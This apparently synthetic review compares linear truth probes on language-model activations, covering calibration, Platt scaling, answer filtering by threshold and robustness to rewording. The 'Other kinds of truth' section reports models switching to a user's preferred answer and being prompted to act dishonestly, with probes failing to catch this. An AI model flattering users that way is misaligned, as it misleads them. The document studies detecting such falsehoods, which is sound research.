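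Bao and colleagues describe Platt scaling only for the SVM, which gives the SVM an advantage on those two metrics. Logistic regression learns its probabilities from the same statements that determine its weights, while Platt scaling fits the SVM's curve to scores on held-out statements. A mass-mean score can go through a standard sigmoid, but the method doesn't fit the sigmoid's steepness to the labels. The effect could be large. If a probe gives 0.99 to a group of answers of which 70% are true, its Brier score on them is 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99² ≈ 0.29. A curve that lowered the 0.99 to 0.7 would reduce the score to 0.21.

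The tests with facts in the prompt fit this explanation. Logistic regression on SciQ and BoolQ, the neural network on BoolQ and mass-mean on XSum all ranked answers better but were less well calibrated when the prompt included examples. Bao and colleagues suspect that the cause is overconfidence, which a fitted curve can correct. They list no such case for the SVM.

The geometric explanation is weaker, because Bao and colleagues also class mass-mean as a geometric method, and logistic regression defines a flat boundary with a perpendicular direction just as the SVM does. The probes had nearly equal AUROC in the negation test on Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the question-answering comparison. The SVM's direction may still have been somewhat better on MMLU and TriviaQA, but the calibration results don't show this.

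A fair test would fit all the probes to the same activations, fit a Platt curve to each on the same held-out folds, and compare ECE and Brier scores before and after scaling. Recording the activations takes most of the compute, so comparing several probes would add little. Until someone runs this test, logistic regression with Platt scaling is a serious alternative to the SVM.

### Evidence from other studies

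Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, trained the same four kinds of probe on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their data included fact-checking claims, film plots and legal questions, and they held out 20% for testing. Logistic regression and the linear SVM were the most accurate, mass-mean was reasonably accurate, and the neural network did worse. This supports using a linear probe but gives no reason to prefer the SVM to logistic regression. Adarsh and colleagues compared only accuracy, so their results don't show which probe gives better probabilities.

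An SVM also did well in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), which tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and the correct label for these was "neither true nor false". A multiclass SVM that read the final token performed about as well as the probe Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed for the task, although it transferred less well to other topics. Its performance fell when they applied it to every token and took the class with the highest score anywhere in the sentence. Part of that fall is expected because the SVM was trained only on final tokens, but it is still a reason against using such a probe to mark which words in an answer are false.

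They also tested whether each direction affects the model's output, by shifting activations along it and measuring how much more the correct continuation changed than a random one. The mass-mean direction had the weakest effect, and the SVM's "true" direction had a somewhat stronger one. This is some evidence that an SVM direction can influence a model's output, although this SVM had three classes and was trained on different data than the SVM Bao and colleagues used.

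Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that passing a score through a sigmoid doesn't make it a calibrated probability. Platt scaling partly answers this objection by fitting the sigmoid to labelled outcomes. But the labels record whether statements are true in the world, so a well-calibrated 0.5 means that about half of the statements with that score are true. It doesn't show whether the model is uncertain about a particular statement or the probe can't classify its activation. A two-class probe also has no "neither" class, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that binary probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false.

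The broadest recent comparison that includes CCS is *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 methods for detecting false or unsupported output. These included SAPLMA, a supervised neural-network probe of the kind that Bao and colleagues used. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CCS had an AUROC of 0.56 and SAPLMA had 0.81. Across four models and eight kinds of task, CCS scored lower than SAPLMA in 30 of the 32 combinations. SAPLMA had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples from each dataset. CCS also needs pairs of opposite statements, which free-form answers don't naturally provide, so the gap may be smaller on plain statements.

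Marks and Tegmark also ran CCS alongside logistic regression and mass-mean on true and false statements, as did Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. These two studies and the one by Li and colleagues don't include an SVM with Platt scaling, so they don't directly measure how far CCS falls behind it. The transfer results of Bao and colleagues weaken the practical case for CCS. If a probe trained on simple facts also works on exam and trivia questions, CCS saves only easy labelling, such as marking statements about which country a city is in.

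## Using the probe to decide which answers to keep

Bao and colleagues tested their probe as a filter in one experiment, with one model, one set of questions and one threshold, so the result gives only a rough idea of how much a probe trained on simple statements can improve the answers a user sees.

### The selective-answering experiment

Bao and colleagues reused the TriviaQA answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave with 20 worked examples in the prompt, from their comparison of probes. They had sampled 20 answers to each question at temperature 1, so each answer appeared roughly in proportion to the probability the model assigned it. They kept the answers that the SVM probe gave a probability above 0.5.

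Of the sampled answers, 55.29% were correct. The filter kept 80.26% of the sampled answers, and 64.06% of the kept answers were correct. The following table, calculated from these percentages, shows what happens to 100 answers. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Per 100 answers (derived) | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 51.4 | 28.8 | 80.3 |
| Rejected | 3.9 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
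| All | 55.3 | 44.7 | 100 |

The probe keeps 93% of the correct answers but removes only about 35% of the wrong ones. More than a third of the answers the user sees are still wrong. A rejection is more informative than an acceptance, since about four in five rejected answers are wrong.

The threshold explains part of this modest result. Only 55 of every 100 answers are correct, so any filter that keeps 80 must keep some wrong ones. A perfect filter at that coverage would reach an accuracy of 55.29/80.26 = 68.9%, and a random one would stay at 55.3%. The probe achieved about two thirds of the possible gain. If we treat "kept" and "rejected" as the only two scores, its AUROC is (0.93 + 0.35)/2 = 0.64. The full range of probabilities may give a higher AUROC.

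### What the test omits

The test leaves out two baselines, other probes and the model's own confidence. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that a language model can judge its own answers when asked whether they are true. Bao and colleagues cite that work as their inspiration but don't run the method. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) compared the method with logistic regression probes on medical exam questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher on two small Gemma models, but the two methods tied on Llama-3-8B and were within 0.01 of each other on Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result suggests that asking the model might have worked about as well as the probe in the TriviaQA test, although the task and the probe were different.

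With 20 samples per question, the number of samples that agree can also serve as a baseline, and it needs no activations. Mishra and colleagues found that their probe beat a version of this baseline by 6 to 11 points of AUROC, but they drew only three samples per question, and agreement among 20 would be a finer measure.

Bao and colleagues also pool the answers to all questions, so their figures don't show whether the probe can pick the right answer to a given question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 18 of 20 samples and another in 2 of 20. A filter that drops every answer to the second question raises accuracy from 50% to 90% without separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. It could help decide when the model should not answer, but not which answer it should give. A fuller test would measure how often the highest-scoring answer to each question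 is correct, and how many questions have no answer left after filtering.

### Choosing a threshold from the cost of errors

A threshold of 0.5 suits a system in which showing a wrong answer costs as much as withholding a correct one. More generally, let showing a wrong answer cost c_w and withholding a correct one cost c_r. If an answer has probability p of being correct, showing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w and withholding it has an expected cost of p·c_r. Showing it is cheaper when

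p > c_w / (c_w + c_r).

If showing a wrong answer is four times as bad as withholding a correct one, the threshold is 0.8, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. The rule changes when a person reviews and corrects the withheld answers. If each review carries a penalty of r and each wrong answer shown carries a penalty of c_w, the system should show an answer when (1 − p)c_w < r, or p > 1 − r/c_w. With r = 1 and c_w = 20, the threshold is 0.95.

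In the derived table, filtering at 0.5 removes 15.9 wrong answers and loses 3.9 correct ones compared with showing every answer. The filter therefore helps unless losing a correct answer is more than about four times as bad as showing a wrong one. Compared with showing no answers, it gains 51.4 correct answers and adds 28.8 wrong ones, so showing none is better if a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a lost correct one. A higher threshold might still be worthwhile, but Bao and colleagues tried only 0.5.

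### Drawing an accuracy-coverage curve

An accuracy-coverage curve shows the share of answers kept and their accuracy at every threshold. Drawing it requires graded answers that were not used to train the probe. These are sorted from the highest score to the lowest, and accuracy is computed for the top answer, the top two, and so on. Answers with equal scores must be added at the same time because no threshold can separate them.

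For example, suppose ten sorted answers are correct, correct, correct, wrong, correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong and wrong.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 60% | 5 | 83% |
| 8 | 80% | 6 | 75% |
| 10 | 100% | 6 | 60% |

The curve can rise and fall, especially with few answers, but it always ends at the model's unfiltered accuracy. Only two points are known for the TriviaQA test: 64.06% accuracy at 80.26% coverage and 55.29% at full coverage.

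Platt scaling can't improve this curve, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. It only changes which point on the curve a threshold such as 0.5 corresponds to. Someone with enough graded answers from the task can set a threshold directly on the SVM's raw score. Platt scaling is more useful when the threshold has to be based on how bad each kind of error is, or when other people need to read the scores as probabilities.

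Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, chose thresholds this way for a system that acts on some answers and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Their probe was logistic regression on the final layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on about 75,000 of the model's own graded answers. They tested it on another 10,705, about 98% of which came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Before filtering, 81% of the model's answers were correct. The table gives coverage at three accuracy targets for the probe and for the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer.

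| Accuracy target | Probe | Model's token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 71.8% |
| 95% | 62.1% | 15.4% |
| 97% | 38.2% | 8.4% |

The AUROC scores were 0.88 and 0.80, a small gap given the fourfold difference in coverage at the 95% target. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while coverage at a strict target depends on how many errors rank near the top. At that target, 43% of the answers sent for review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers spent more of their time on real errors. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on graded answers to the same kinds of questions, while the token probabilities involved no training on correctness.

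A threshold chosen and tested on the same answers can look better than it is. Alves and Vermeersch checked for this by splitting their test answers into ten parts, choosing the threshold on nine and measuring accuracy and coverage on the tenth. The probe still met all three targets, and its coverage hardly changed. With a threshold set for 97% accuracy, a classifier that used only the text of the question and answer reached 94.2% on the held-out parts, so it made nearly twice as many errors as intended.

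Small samples make this problem worse. If 200 kept answers are 95% correct, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and larger if many of the answers are to the same questions. A cautious user would therefore aim for somewhat higher accuracy than they need. Alves and Vermeersch give no formal guarantee for their thresholds, but they cite methods that can provide one. Both authors work for a consultancy that funded the study, and they haven't released their code.

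### Why calibration fails on new data

Platt scaling is fitted to one dataset, and the relationship between scores and truth can differ in new data even if the ranking of answers stays the same. In the earlier example, with A = −2 and B = 0.1, a score of 0.8 gave a probability of 0.82. If a new prompt format lowers every score by 1, the same answer scores −0.2 and its probability falls to 0.38. The answers keep the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but a filter that keeps answers above 0.5 now rejects this one. Changing B to −1.9 restores the original probabilities.

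Calibration can also fail when correct answers become rarer, even if the scores within the true and false groups are distributed as before. Suppose a probability of 0.82, or odds of about 4.5 to 1, is right when half of the answers are correct. If only a fifth are correct, the odds fall by a factor of four to about 1.1 to 1, and the right probability is 0.53. Changing B can correct this shift too. If the scores of true and false answers overlap more than before, the curve also needs to be flatter, but changing A or B won't restore the probe's lost ability to rank true answers above false ones.

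Bao and colleagues faced this risk because they fitted the Platt curve to simple statements and then applied it to trivia answers. Alves and Vermeersch measured a similar change when they applied their probe to six reading-comprehension datasets it hadn't been trained on. Its average AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.82, but the results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 varied widely between datasets. The AUROC was 0.82 on both DuoRC, which asks about film plots, and TextbookQA, which asks about school science, but the filter accepted 50% of the correct answers on DuoRC and only 21% on TextbookQA.

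Choosing a new threshold helped only partly. Even when Alves and Vermeersch chose it using the same new answers they tested on, the probe could keep just 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy, a third of its earlier coverage. The other methods kept at most 0.4%. The model was also less accurate on these datasets, with 65% of its answers correct instead of 81%, which would make filtering harder for any method.

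### How much recalibration helps

Platt scaling can correct a badly calibrated probe very well when there are plenty of graded answers from the same task. On their original datasets, Alves and Vermeersch fitted the curve to nine tenths of the test answers at a time and applied it to the rest. The probe's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09. They did not repeat this on the six new datasets, so the result doesn't show how well the correction carries over to new kinds of questions.

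Part of the original error came from a change in marking. The training questions had one accepted answer each, while the test questions often had several, so the model got credit for more of its answers on the test. When Alves and Vermeersch marked the test against one accepted answer per question, the part of the Brier score due to miscalibration fell from 0.07 to 0.03. A team that changes its marking rules should therefore recalibrate, even if the model and questions stay the same.

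Mishra and colleagues used far fewer answers. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, with a correct and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet language. They trained logistic regression probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression as ways of correcting the probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can have any number of steps but never decreases.

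| Correction | Mean ECE over 16 combinations of model and style |
|---|---|
| None | 0.341 |
| Platt scaling | 0.135 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.234 |

Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression overfitted, which is plausible because each correction was fitted to only about 100 items. Platt's curve is less flexible, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns, which helps when there are few graded answers.

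After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 0.05, the usual limit for good calibration. But the test sets were about as small as the calibration sets. With 100 items spread over up to ten bins, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE of roughly 0.1. Much of the remaining ECE of 0.135 may therefore be noise, and a larger test set would be needed to tell.

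The threshold that best separated correct from wrong answers also varied with writing style, ranging from 0.04 to 1.00 for one of the four models. A threshold chosen on textbook prose could therefore reject nearly all correct answers, or accept nearly all wrong ones, when the questions come from patients.

### Reworded inputs

Recalibration can't help if the change in wording also damages the ranking. Mishra and colleagues measured this damage separately for changes in writing style, medical specialty and question source. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on textbook prose. It fell by about 0.10 on average in the other three styles, most of all on clinical notes, and by only 0.03 on specialties left out of training.

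Changing the source of the questions lowered AUROC more, by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical entrance exams. AUROC on MedMCQA was between 0.52 and 0.60, so filtering those answers would be little better than choosing at random. Rewriting 100 of the MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). Mishra and colleagues conclude, by elimination, that the cause is probably how the exam's wrong answers were written. If so, a probe that detects one set of plausible errors may miss another, and a model's own mistakes may differ from both.

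*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested more superficial changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences into an unusual word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a low score means that true and false statements were harder to separate in the activations, not that a probe failed to transfer.

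On simple true and false statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, meaning as the model gave lower probability to the words it read. The slope relating AUROC to perplexity was −0.46 for the linear probe, −0.43 for a neural network and −0.64 when the model judged the statements itself. On MMLU, the linear probe's slope was −1.89. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so their units are unclear. The slopes are therefore a safer guide to the direction and relative size of the effect than to how much a typo lowers AUROC.

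The decline also appeared on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so a filter might reject good answers because a question is badly typed. The steepness of the decline varied by model. On simple statements, the linear probe's slope was −0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama but about zero for a small Gemma model. Negation didn't reduce AUROC when the probe had trained on negated statements. This suggests that the activations separate true from false negated statements, even where a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails to separate them.

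### Other kinds of truth

A factual probe can miss falsehoods even when the wording is ordinary, such as when the model has changed its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked their 70-billion-parameter Llama science and maths questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on this data, but more than 0.95 on the kind of data they had trained on.

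The result was similar when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made a true statement the unexpected one. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. It had apparently learned something closer to whether a statement met the user's expectations than to whether it was true.

The problem with switched answers is worse in models trained to act as assistants. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on switched answers in the base model and 0.59 in the chat version. Bao and colleagues ran their filter on a base model, so their result may overstate how well it would work for a chatbot whose users state their opinions.

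To explain when probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the weight vectors w_A and w_B of probes trained on two datasets, using

w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test items. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across datasets, while the ordinary angle between the weight vectors explained 56%. The high figure is less surprising once one sees it as a correlation, since a probe that agrees with a nearly perfect one will usually rank items well. It also requires a probe trained on the new data. Anyone with the labels to train one can measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

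Training on more varied data is a more practical remedy. It worked for the probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets, and Mishra and colleagues recovered about 0.06 AUROC on the non-textbook styles by training on all four styles. But varied training data can't cover changes that nobody anticipated, so Alves and Vermeersch recommend also checking a share of the answers the filter accepts. Reviewers who see only the rejected answers can't notice when errors become more common among the accepted ones.
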